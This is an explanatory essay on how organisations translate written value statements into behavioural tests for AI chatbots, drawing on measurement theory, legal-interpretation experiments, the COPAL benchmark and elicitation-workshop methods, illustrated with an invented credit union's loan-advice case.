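# Whose reading of an organisation's values governs AI behavioural tests

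## From a written value to a test a model can pass or fail

Many organisations publish value statements, which are sentences about what they stand for or how they will act. An organisation that lets an AI model answer its customers may want to know whether the answers live up to such a statement. The usual way to find out is a behavioural test, which consists of a set of cases that testers put to the model and a rule for deciding whether each answer is acceptable. Whoever writes the rule must decide what the statement requires in particular situations. Lawyers, compliance and ethics staff, product managers, counter staff and customers often disagree about this. Each of their views is a reading of the value statement, and which answers pass depends on the reading used in the rule.

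### The parts of a behavioural test

A case consists of a situation or request, such as a patient's message describing a rash to a clinic's chatbot, and the model's answer. A criterion is a written condition that the answer must meet to pass; the clinic might write "offers no diagnosis". Several criteria make up a rubric. A rater checks the answer against each criterion and records a verdict, called the label, which in the simplest tests is pass or fail. The score is the share of cases that pass.

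Human raters are slow and expensive, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's answers against the written criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That check helps only if the human judgements agree or someone has already chosen among them.

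Most published tests of language models avoid this difficulty because they have an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published tests for comparing models) from leading conferences and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a correct one. Only 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. A value such as "respect" has no answer key, and there is little official guidance on how to test for it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before testing, but its document doesn't cover testing how a model tends to behave or building new tests, both of which an organisation has to do when it tests a model against its own values.

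### Why test an open-weight model at all

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an organisation can run, test and adapt it on its own machines. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, lists lower cost, local deployment and weights that an institution can audit among the advantages of such models.

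A downloaded model usually comes without any account of how its developer meant it to behave. Even the strongest openly released models typically lack the data, code and values behind them, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a family of models from Swiss public institutions. Apertus is an exception, since its developers publish the charter that guided part of its training. But they did not write the charter for any particular clinic or lender, so a deployer still has to test how the model treats that institution's customers.

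General safety testing is not enough to show whether a model follows an organisation's values. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, point out that conventional safety work targets overtly harmful or offensive output, but a model can break a company's own rules without producing either. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the developer of an open-weight model recommends that deployers run safety evaluations in their own language and domain before launch.

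Test results from someone else's setting may not carry over. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture or which of two outcomes is better. Sometimes the model chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and sometimes it chose with no task. The task changed the choices far more than rewording the question did. The rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. None of the tasks was customer service, so the size of the effect at a help desk is unknown, but the findings are still a good reason to test a model in the role it will have.

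### Four levels between a word and a score

Social scientists met the same problem long before there were chatbots. Nobody can read "democracy" or "ideology" off an instrument, and scholars who want to measure such things must first say what they mean by them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It distinguishes four levels:

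1. The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a term.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, specific enough to connect the term with things an observer could find.
3. The measurement instrument is whatever does the finding: annotation guidelines, raters, classifiers, scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the labels or numbers that come out.

The running example is text that demeans social groups. As a background concept, this covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. To systematize it, the evaluators choose some groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and identify observable patterns in demeaning text. Research on language suggests several, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes a variable that counts its occurrences in an answer, and the sum of the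 counts is the amount of demeaning text in that answer. The next step is operationalization, in which the evaluators build the instrument. They decide who will do the counting (linguists, members of the groups, or paid crowdworkers), write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilots. They then apply the instrument to a set of answers to get the measurements. Finally, they examine whether the measurements mean what they should, and may return to the definition as a result. A person with a disability might object, for instance, that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

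In a test of an organisation's values, the value statement with all its possible readings is the background concept. One reading of it, spelled out, is the systematized concept. The rubric, the raters and any LLM judge make up the instrument, and the labels are the measurements.

The choice between readings therefore happens in the step from background concept to systematized concept. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in a shorter paper under the same title, give the example of hate speech, which some people understand as speech that promotes violence and others as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A post that calls a minority unfit to vote but doesn't urge violence is hate speech only on the second understanding. More careful raters or a better classifier would not remove this difference, because it arises before any post is rated or classified.

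This is why Wallach and colleagues want to separate conceptual debates, about whether the definition captures the right thing, from operational debates, about whether the instrument applies the definition properly. A branch manager or a customer can take part in a conceptual debate without knowing anything about machine learning. If nobody writes the definition down, the guidelines and scoring code still contain a choice of meaning, but few people outside the technical team can read them.

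In practice, evaluators often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the workers had to rely on their own understanding. Wallach and colleagues note that they could differ on whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call systematization the step that current evaluations "most often skip". They say this is because it takes hard thought, literature work and consultation, and because it is tempting to define a concept by whatever is easy to measure.

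In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with many possible definitions or no clear one. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks, with "harmlessness" as their example. A one-line definition of harmlessness leaves the rater to decide most of what counts as harmless.

Different specifications of the same concept can lead to quite different labels for the same texts. For each of two concepts, Agarwal and colleagues compared three detailed specifications, two drafted by AI systems and one that the researchers drew from an academic paper. They applied each specification to the same texts and measured how well the labels from one predicted the labels from another, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The values ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hateful rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32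 for empathy in conversations with AI. Some of the gap reflects how finely the specifications divide their categories rather than differences in substance, and two concepts are a small sample.

Software can now supply the interpretation of a written value without anyone noticing. Anthropic's tool Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates behavioural tests from a short description of a behaviour. A language model first writes a detailed interpretation of what the user wants to measure, and later stages invent scenarios, run them and score the results. Gupta and colleagues tell users to specify the behaviour precisely and inspect sample cases, and they report that different models interpret behaviours differently. If a user enters a value statement and skips the inspection, the model's interpretation becomes the systematized concept.

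### COPAL and the handling contract

The closest thing to a published test of organisation-specific conduct is COPAL, presented in *Beyond Single-Policy* by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan. They generated 30 simulated companies in 30 industries, with 882 policy rules in total, and instructed each of nine models to act as each company's chatbot. Each of the 900 test requests involves more than one rule. In one, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options. One rule lets the chatbot describe products, including ingredients and nutrition facts, and another forbids personalised medical advice. A flat refusal withholds information the first rule allows, while telling the customer "this one is safe for you" breaks the second.

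Each request comes with a handling contract, which lists what the answer must provide (here, general product information) and what it must avoid (personal health advice). The answer counts as an error if the judge finds that something required is missing or something forbidden is present. The error rate is the share of answers with an error.

The failure rate across the nine models was 33.1%, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, though newer models have since appeared. Five of the models also answered simplified requests that involved one rule at a time, and failed on only 2.4% to 4.2% of them. The researchers designed the full requests to be hard, so 33.1% is not an estimate of everyday failure. When a language model wrote requests from the rules alone, two trial models failed on 4.0%, compared with 31.9% under the full method. The pattern was similar but milder in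 1,000 real exchanges from one company's chatbots. Several policies applied in 47.6% of the exchanges, and 29.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 9.4% where a single policy applied.

On 200 answers that people had also labelled, an LLM judge given the contract agreed with the human label 80.5% of the time. The same judge agreed 56.5% of the time when given only the company's full list of policies. Much of the difficulty of judging lay in working out what the rules jointly required, which a contract spells out beforehand.

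Someone still has to settle what a value means before it can be turned into a contract. In COPAL language models drafted the contracts, and when Liu and colleagues had two other models check a sample, the two agreed on all 120. This shows that the contracts follow from the text of the rules as language models read it. The simulated companies have no legal department or customers who might read the rules differently. The rules are also far more definite than a value statement. People could argue over whether telling a diabetic customer the sugar content of a sandwich breaks the rule "Do not provide personalized medical advice", but "Treat people with respect" leaves much more room for argument. There is also little experience of involving outsiders in the definition. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*,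 found little earlier work on how community members could help turn a background concept into a systematized one.

### A credit union and a question about a loan

In an invented example, a credit union, which is a lender owned by its members, uses an open-weight model for the chat window on its website. Its value statement reads, "We are straight with members and treat them with respect."

A member who is behind on payments asks whether a consolidation loan (a new loan that pays off several old debts) is a good idea. The model's reply contains a list of the costs of such a loan, a statement that it cannot advise the member whether to take one, and the name of a debt adviser. Does the reply pass?

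- Legal might pass it, since the model made no recommendation that the member could later hold against the credit union.
- Compliance might pass it only if the list includes every cost that the credit union has a duty to disclose.
- Ethics might fail it, on the ground that keeping quiet about a probable bad deal is not being straight.
- Product might fail it because the member wanted help with a decision and left without any.
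- Frontline staff might accept the content and fail the manner: someone in arrears got a price list before a kind word.
- The member might call it a brush-off, or might be relieved that nobody tried to sell anything.

The raters may all have read the answer carefully and understood the task, which makes this a disputed case, where closer attention will not bring them to agree. Their work and their stake in the outcome lead them to different readings. Under one definition, being straight means stating every cost and claiming nothing the model cannot support, so the answer passes. Under another, it means answering the question the member asked, including saying "probably not" where the facts point that way, so the same answer fails.

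The choice of definition affects the score. Suppose the credit union's test has 100 cases, that in 30 of them a member asks for advice and the model responds as it did here, and that nobody disputes the other 70, all of which pass. The model scores 100% under the narrower definition and 70% under the broader one for the same answers. A manager who sees only the score cannot tell which definition produced it. The results sheet has room for one label per case, but six parties have a view on what it should be, so someone has to decide whose judgement to record.

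## Why staff and affected people read the same value differently

Suppose the board of the invented credit union proposed its promise to be straight with members and treat them with respect, and everyone there approved it, but they now disagree about whether the chat reply on the consolidation loan keeps that promise. They could all accept the promise because it was vague. They interpret it differently because they have different habits of reading rules, different jobs to protect and different knowledge of what happens to people who fall behind on a loan.

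### A sentence that everyone could sign

Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of organisational communication, argued in 1984 that organisations often have good reason to be unclear, though most teachers and practitioners in his field recommended clarity. He reasoned that people in organisations have several goals at once, many of them in conflict, and that vague wording can serve them well. He called this strategic ambiguity and described three effects. It lets people with different views support the same statement, which he called "unified diversity". It lets them change course by reinterpreting the statement instead of rewriting it. It also helps people who already hold a privileged position to keep it.

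At the credit union, the lawyer could take "straight" to mean making no false claims, and a loan officer could take it to mean giving frank advice, so both could vote for it. The lawyer would probably have objected if the board had proposed "Our chat assistant tells members when a loan looks like a bad idea". The ethics officer would not have supported "Our chat assistant never comments on whether a loan is wise".

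Research in real organisations partly supports Eisenberg. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe groups that interpreted one ambiguous goal to suit their own interests and still managed to act together. However, *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, a study of a business school's plans to become more international, reports that people there sometimes appealed to common values to protect particular interests. A product manager at the credit union who dislikes a warning that puts members off loans could do the same by calling it disrespectful to tell adults how to borrow. Colleagues would have trouble telling whether the objection was sincere.

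*The Burden of Ambiguity* (Edenfield, 2018), a two-year study of a cooperative pub, is the closest published case to the credit union. Customers owned shares in the pub, and its workers managed it with a board of directors. Vague bylaws helped the pub because people could reinterpret its goals to allow changes it needed to become solvent. But Edenfield found that vague job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. The lead bartender, for example, was to "act as pseudo-manager" and answered to both the board and the workers' collective. In Edenfield's account, whether ambiguity helps depends partly on whether the text deals with abstract principles or concrete matters.

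A test criterion is about as concrete as an organisation's writing gets, since a reply either meets it or doesn't. Writing the criterion therefore removes the ambiguity that let people agree on the value statement. People who thought they agreed find out that they didn't, and they may well blame the test for a disagreement that already existed. If the head of lending has always decided informally what "straight" means, a written criterion would end that, so they also have a reason to want the criterion kept vague.

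Better drafting would not have prevented disagreement over some words. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1955) described concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Art and democracy are standard examples. Gallie insisted that such disputes are genuine because each side has respectable arguments and evidence, even though no argument can settle them. An observer would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole dispute to the participants' psychology.

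Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, applies Gallie's idea to workplace terms such as "professionalism" and restates his conditions. The concept must matter to people, stay open to revision and be complex enough that reasonable people can weigh its parts differently. The people disputing it must also know that they disagree, and must share an exemplar that each side claims to represent truly.

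"Respect" seems to qualify. It covers courtesy, candour, concern for a person's interests and acceptance of the person's own choices, and in the loan case these conflict. Telling the member "probably not" puts candour and concern first, while keeping quiet leaves the choice to the member. The staff may even share an exemplar. For example, the tellers might remember a long-retired branch manager for his patience, while the ethics officer remembers him for the loans he talked people out of. "Straight" seems a weaker candidate, because some of the disagreement about it may be ordinary vagueness, which the credit union could fix by stating whether being straight includes volunteering an opinion.

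A sharper definition can end a dispute over a word that is merely vague. If the word is essentially contested, a definition settles what the test will count, but people will still argue about whether it is the right definition. It is hard to know in advance which kind of dispute it is, because nobody can show that a dispute will never end. A team that declares a value essentially contested too early may abandon an argument it could have resolved.

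### The letter of a rule and its purpose

Even when a rule's wording is definite, people can reach different verdicts, because some follow its words and others its purpose when the two conflict. Legal theorists call the first approach textualism and the second purposivism.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around barking. The owner said the ban was meant to spare customers a nuisance. Each volunteer then judged four of eight possible breaches. The share who said the rule had been broken was 96% for a misbehaved dog, 90% for a quiet dog that looked like a toy in a purse, 48% for a guide dog and 7% for a goldfish. The volunteers did not dispute the facts about the guide dog. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 6.45 for being a dog and 2.52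 for bothering other customers, but they disagreed about which of these facts determined whether the rule had been broken.

Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, had 119 people make quick judgements about eight rules, such as "No one may wear shoes in the house", announced to keep the house clean. Participants called it a violation 65% of the time when a guest broke only a rule's wording, for example by wearing clean new sneakers, and 26% of the time when a guest defeated only its purpose, for example by bleeding on the carpet from a bare toe. They took longer to judge these mixed cases than the clear ones. Wording influenced their judgements more than purpose did, but a sizeable minority disagreed with the majority in both kinds of mixed case.

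The loan reply is like the guide dog example. Every sentence in it is true, so it keeps to the letter of "straight". But it defeats the purpose of being straight if that purpose is to give members a fair idea of whether a loan will help them.

There is evidence that lawyers follow the letter of a rule more closely than laypeople do. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) ran a survey experiment in 15 countries and found that people mostly went by a rule's letter when deciding what violated it. The tendency varied a good deal between countries, because moral judgements of the act carried more weight in some than in others. Legal experts kept closer to the text because they were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral view of the act aside altogether.

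The researchers then tested a possible explanation, that literal meaning works as a focal point, an answer people can expect one another to choose without talking. People who disagree about what is right can still predict how others will read the words. In a two-player game, the players could not communicate and had an incentive to give matching answers, and this pushed them towards the literal meaning. Across all the studies, 5,794 people took part.

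The experiments only weakly support the idea that the credit union's lawyer passes the reply because lawyers are literal-minded. Participants decided whether somebody had broken a rule, whereas a company lawyer has a client and usually has to work out how a member, a court or a regulator could interpret a reply. A lawyer might think the reply evasive and still pass it because it creates no liability. The finding is also an average, so an individual lawyer may still read values by their purpose.

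Lawyers are not more literal than laypeople on every subject. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on an earlier survey in which laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools answered the same questions about contracts. The laypeople were more likely to believe that a court would enforce terms that they considered unfair and that the signer had not truly consented to. A member of the credit union may therefore take its small print more literally than its lawyer does. Eight language models showed the same pattern, and most were closer to the laypeople than to the professionals, so an LLM judge will not necessarily read a disclosure as a lawyer would. In *Inside the Treaty Interpreter's Mind*, moral considerations influenced both laypeople and experts when they interpreted international treaties.

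How people read a rule also depends on their instructions. Katz, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, ran experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for one party swayed them less when he told them to follow the plain meaning of the law than when he told them to consider the legislature's intention or good policy. Katz treats sympathy as a bias, which makes sense for judges, but a teller at the credit union might think sympathy for someone in arrears is part of what "respect" requires. Telling raters to stick to the wording would therefore favour one side of the dispute.

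The coordination game may matter more to a test designer than the comparison of lawyers with laypeople. Raters often work separately, and the people who run the test want their labels to match, which is close to the conditions of the game. A rater who wants to match the others has reason to check something literal, such as whether the reply mentions every fee, and to ignore whether the member got an honest answer. Raters could then agree closely without sharing a view of what being straight requires. This is an extrapolation, since Hannikainen and colleagues studied players applying rules, not raters judging a chatbot.

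### Duties, targets and discretion

At the credit union, the lawyer answers for claims that members bring, and the compliance officer answers for what a regulator's examiner finds. They may have to deal with a reply that recommends the wrong loan or leaves out a required cost, but probably not with one that teaches the member nothing, because few people sue over an unhelpful chat. This can affect what they notice in the transcript even if neither is cynical. The ethics officer isn't influenced by these responsibilities and can ask whether the member was better off.

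Product managers work under different pressures. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them in the United States, most in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. In the survey, 76.6% reported that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use of generative AI looks like, and 37.0% mentioned a lack of incentives. Interviewees described careers that depend on releasing products to customers. One, under the pseudonym Jae, described the frustration of being unable to get a promotion because a product could not be released.

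Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, assumed that other teams had already dealt with the ethical questions. Colleagues tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide what goes ahead. Earlier research that Smith and colleagues cite found that ethics staff spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources. The product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards their leaders set.

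A product manager at the credit union who thinks this way will take the meaning of "respect" from the leadership, which in practice may mean from targets. If the target is the share of chats that end without a call to a branch, a respectful reply is one that deals with the request on the spot. Smith and colleagues asked about responsible AI in general and did not have anyone interpret a value statement, so the link between incentives and how staff read a value is an inference.

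The survey fits the idea that people in these jobs respond to what leaders ask of them. Respondents who reported leadership commitment had about 2 to 4.5 times the odds of adopting each of eight responsible practices. Those whose organisation had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But these are self-reports from a single survey, and careful organisations may be more likely to have both the policy and the practice.

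Frontline staff have more freedom than their place in the hierarchy suggests. The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public on behalf of the state. These workers have more cases than they have time for, vague or conflicting goals, and clients whose situations the rules don't cover. So they have to use discretion, for example in deciding who gets extra time and when to apply a rule strictly. They also develop routines to cope with the load. Lipsky argued that these routines and decisions add up to the policy the public actually gets.

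A credit union teller is in a similar position, although a credit union is not a state agency and its members can take their business elsewhere. The tellers have been deciding for years, one member at a time, what respect requires. One may have learned to ask how a person is coping before mentioning any figure, while another may have noticed that some members hate being asked. If a test designer asks which is right, the tellers may well answer that it depends on the member. That answer is reasonable at a counter, but it is very hard to turn into a rubric, because the designer has to state beforehand what the reply should contain without being able to see the member.

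Lipsky's account also gives a reason not to assume that frontline staff read a value the way members do. Workers' routines help them get through the day, but what is easiest for the worker is not always best for the client. For example, staff may offer a kind word before the price list because members want it or because it keeps the queue calm.

### What each group knows

Some disagreements come from knowledge more than from values or incentives. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria for judging AI answers from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor, and five language models. Each person considered three requests in one field, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. They wrote criteria after reading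 only the request, then read three AI answers and revised their criteria or added new ones.

The experts drew on professional standards. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the recommended daily values of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. In general, the experts cared about what information an answer contained, while the lay users cared about whether they could follow and use it, including its layout and the cost of the food. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that called for follow-up questions, for instance about dietary history, while the lay users wrote none. The dietitians also wrote criteria about the safety of a diet both before and after seeing answers, which the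 lay users did at neither stage.

The language models' criteria mostly restated the request in general terms, and sometimes they contradicted the experts. One model's criteria required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. In algebra, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first hint, but a model's criteria also required the next steps. These were models from 2024 with minimal instructions, so current ones may write better criteria. The contradictions still show that a fuller answer can look better than it is to someone without teaching experience.

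The groups' criteria became more similar once they had read actual answers. When the dietitians saw only the request, they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable. After seeing the answers, they wrote an average of 4.2. All the groups also began basing criteria on features the answers happened to have. Some of this is learning, but Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria can end up fitted to flawed answers. The study was small, and nine of the ten lay users had a university degree, which members in arrears may not have.

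At the credit union, a debt specialist would know that a consolidation loan can lower the monthly payment but cost more in total, because the borrower pays for longer. The specialist might fail any reply that leaves this out. A member who has never heard of the problem cannot ask for a warning about it. The member may also know something the specialist doesn't, such as that the last two lenders wrote "I cannot advise you" before they stopped answering. In cases like these, people may come to agree once they hear what the others know, without anyone having to give up a value.

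People who build AI systems bring a different kind of knowledge, about what a model can do. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models. One recalled that colleagues had left out some of the requirements and "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". A developer at the credit union might similarly drop "notices when a member is distressed" because it is too hard to check, which would narrow the working definition of respect without anyone discussing what it should include.

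The criteria an expert writes may be an imperfect record of what the expert thinks a good answer is. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The teaching experts helped to write the criteria but struggled because they knew little about AI. Both this study and the one by Chiang and colleagues drew heavily on educational chatbots, and five of the ten people whom Chiang and colleagues interviewed came from a single project.

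None of this research compares how legal, compliance and frontline staff judge the same AI answers, which is the comparison a credit union most needs. The studies of AI tests compared experts with lay users or developers with experts. The legal experiments compared lawyers with laypeople, but on rules, contracts and treaties, and the research on product managers included no other profession. The verdicts that the example assigns to the six parties are therefore guesses from their roles, and role may explain less than one would think. Volunteers, most of them without legal training, split almost evenly over the guide dog, so two tellers might disagree about the loan reply as sharply as a teller and a lawyer.

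## Running workshops that bring the different readings out

The credit union can find out how its staff and members read "straight" by having them judge the same cases and explain their verdicts. An elicitation workshop is a set of sessions designed for this purpose. It has eight steps:

1. Choose the participants.
2. Collect cases.
3. Have each person judge the cases alone.
4. Compare the verdicts.
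5. Discuss the reasons.
6. Draft criteria.
7. Run the model under the draft.
8. Revise.

The workshop should produce draft criteria and a list of the cases participants still disagree on. They don't have to resolve these cases, since someone can rule on them later.

Most of the direct evidence comes from two systems that help groups write rules together. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyCraft*, had students write course rules on AI use. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyPad*, had therapists and lawyers write rules for how a model should answer the public. Four researchers worked on both projects. Neither study involved an organisation testing a model against its own value statement, and neither brought staff and customers together.

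### Choosing people and cases

The organisers start from the value statement and a list of everyone who will apply the criteria or be affected by the model's answers. They should include at least two people from each staff group, since colleagues in the same role may also disagree. A common mistake is to invite managers to speak for their teams. Another, when the cases are about people in arrears, is to invite the members who are easiest to reach, such as committee volunteers.

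Whether to mix the groups is a harder choice. A member may not want to talk about debt in front of the staff who handle their account. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) held separate workshops for staff and service users so that each group could speak freely, and gave both the same materials. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) grouped its 12 participants by similar academic discipline to give them a shared vocabulary. But *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, which covers groups that write medical guidelines, favours panels from several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinions. The credit union can do both by starting with separate sessions and mixing the groups later.

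Cases can come from chat logs with the names removed, from complaints and from conversations that tellers remember as difficult. The first of the two PolicyPad studies shows why such cases matter. Over 15 weeks from January to April 2024, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers held 19 online workshops of 60 to 90 minutes with nine experts in clinical mental health, though not all nine came every time. The experts sorted examples of what users write to a chatbot about their mental health, then drafted and voted on rules for the model's replies.

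Feng and colleagues watched these sessions and found that the discussion became richer once the experts had example conversations. One expert read a message from someone with dark thoughts and noticed that the model needed to ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested having the user rate their safety from zero to ten. A third wanted the model to ask what the person could pay for therapy, so that it could refer them to something affordable. When the experts saw the same error in several conversations, they wrote a rule to address it.

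The choice of cases also steers the result, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. If compliance picks them all, participants will spend their time on disclosures, so each group should submit some. Pairs of cases that differ in one detail also help, for example a member who asks what a consolidation loan costs and a member who asks whether to take one. Language models can invent cases quickly, but some of the PolicyCraft students found the invented ones too alike and less reliable than real ones. The 32 students who had AI assistants for inventing cases and for drafting used them only 26 times in three days.

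### Judging alone and comparing verdicts

Each participant now gets the value statement and the cases, and writes down a verdict on each case, with a reason, before hearing anyone else's. The organisers collect the verdicts in a grid with one row per case. This goes wrong if participants confer. It also goes wrong if some judge what the existing rules say while others judge what the answer ought to be, because they are then answering different questions.

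In PolicyCraft, participants make those two judgements separately. For each case, such as a student using AI to find project ideas, they vote on whether it should be allowed, regardless of the current rule. They see other people's votes only after casting their own. They also label whether the rule as written would allow the case, forbid it or leave it unclear. If the majority vote and the label conflict, the system displays an alert suggesting that the rule may need editing.

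In one exchange from the study, a draft rule let students brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas ultimately came from the students. One student added a case that they thought was acceptable but the wording would forbid. Others voted the same way, the alert appeared, and someone rewrote the rule. After a few more changes, a majority supported the rule.

Kuo and colleagues tested the system for three days in two university courses. They randomly split each class into two groups. One group used the full system, and the other used a version without the features for cases, though its members could still raise cases in discussion. At the end, the students voted on the rules their own group had written. A rule counted as having majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of participants.

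| | Class 1, without case features | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, without case features | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |

Students with the full system also found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed. They made 32% of their edits and new rules in response to a case someone else had shared, compared with 19% in the other groups.

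The difference in support is large, but there were only two groups on each side, and members of a group influence one another. Two of the researchers also taught the classes. Students from outside the courses did not rate the two versions of the rules significantly differently. Some preferred the PolicyCraft rules because it was easier to look up what was allowed, while others found them too long to keep track of. Cases seem to help a group write rules that it will support, though not necessarily better ones.

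To compare verdicts, the organisers can show the credit union's participants the grid without names and start with the most divided cases. The written reasons matter even where the verdicts match. Ethics and product might both fail the reply about the consolidation loan, ethics because the model didn't warn the member about a bad deal and product because the member left without help. A reply that said "Yes, apply here" would satisfy product but appal ethics. The organisers can ask participants what change to the reply would change their verdict. The discussion should produce a list of reasons for each divided case, noting who would accept which change.

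### Keeping senior people from settling it

In open discussion, some people talk more than others and the rest defer to them. *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development* (2002), an observational study of groups writing medical guidelines, reports that professional role and status markedly affected how much people contributed. At the credit union, a teller who has just heard the head of legal pass a reply may decide not to say they had failed it.

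Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Participants do not have to meet. They give their opinions and reasons privately to a moderator, who sends everyone a summary without names. Participants may then revise their opinions, and the process repeats until they agree or reach a stopping point fixed in advance.

The nominal group technique brings people together but controls when they speak. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe four stages. Participants first write down ideas in silence. In the round robin, each reads out one idea at a time until the group has heard them all. They then clarify the ideas, and vote on or rank them.

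Participants in a nominal group lose their anonymity, but they can clarify immediately what somebody means by a word, as *From Opinions to Outcomes* points out. This helps considerably when they disagree about the meaning of "straight". In a Delphi questionnaire, two people could argue for several rounds before noticing that one meant accuracy and the other frankness.

*Making better decisions in groups* reports evidence that Delphi leads to better group decisions than unstructured discussion on a variety of tasks. With Delphi, nobody can interrupt, and people worry less about how others will judge them. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites several studies suggesting that the nominal group technique is less accurate and reliable than Delphi. But findings about accuracy are little help to the credit union in choosing a method, because a reading of "respect"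 doesn't turn out right or wrong the way a forecast does.

Neither method removes deference altogether. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that Delphi panels still face pressure towards consensus. Panellists can take confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that knowing which way the majority leans can suppress legitimate dissent even when answers are anonymous. *(Con)Figuring out influence* reports on a modified Delphi about decisions in hospital emergency departments and raises the possibility that some participants changed their answers in the mistaken belief that the majority must be right.

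Anonymity therefore probably reduces deference to a senior person more than deference to a majority. This is a problem with ten staff and two members in the room, because the summary will show the members that they are outnumbered. One remedy is to circulate reasons without vote counts, and another is to drop consensus as the goal. A team studying the values behind public involvement in health research took the second approach in *Exploring areas of consensus and conflict around values underpinning public involvement*. They asked panellists to explain their views and looked for conflict as well as agreement. A Delphi process can also end with the participants agreeing that they will not come any closer, which *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes* calls "consensus regarding dissent".

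### Drafting criteria and watching the model follow them

The participants now turn their reasons into criteria. Each criterion should come with at least one answer that meets it and one that doesn't, so a later reader can see what the group meant.

Groups easily get stuck on wording at this point. The mental health experts spent a lot of time on the exact names of categories, and one said afterwards that they should not have spent so long. The facilitators thought a language model could polish the text later. This is only partly right for a test of values, because an edit that looks like polishing can change which answers pass, as when "mentions the total cost" becomes "warns about the total cost". The group can leave grammar to somebody else, but it should check any new verb.

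The experts in the first study also had no model that followed their draft. For instance, they wrote a rule to stop the model from playing down a user's feelings. A therapist can sometimes do this helpfully, but they thought a model would have difficulty judging when to do it. They never found out whether the rule worked. One expert said that a rule that sounds good may have unforeseen consequences, and asked to see how the rules would work in practice.

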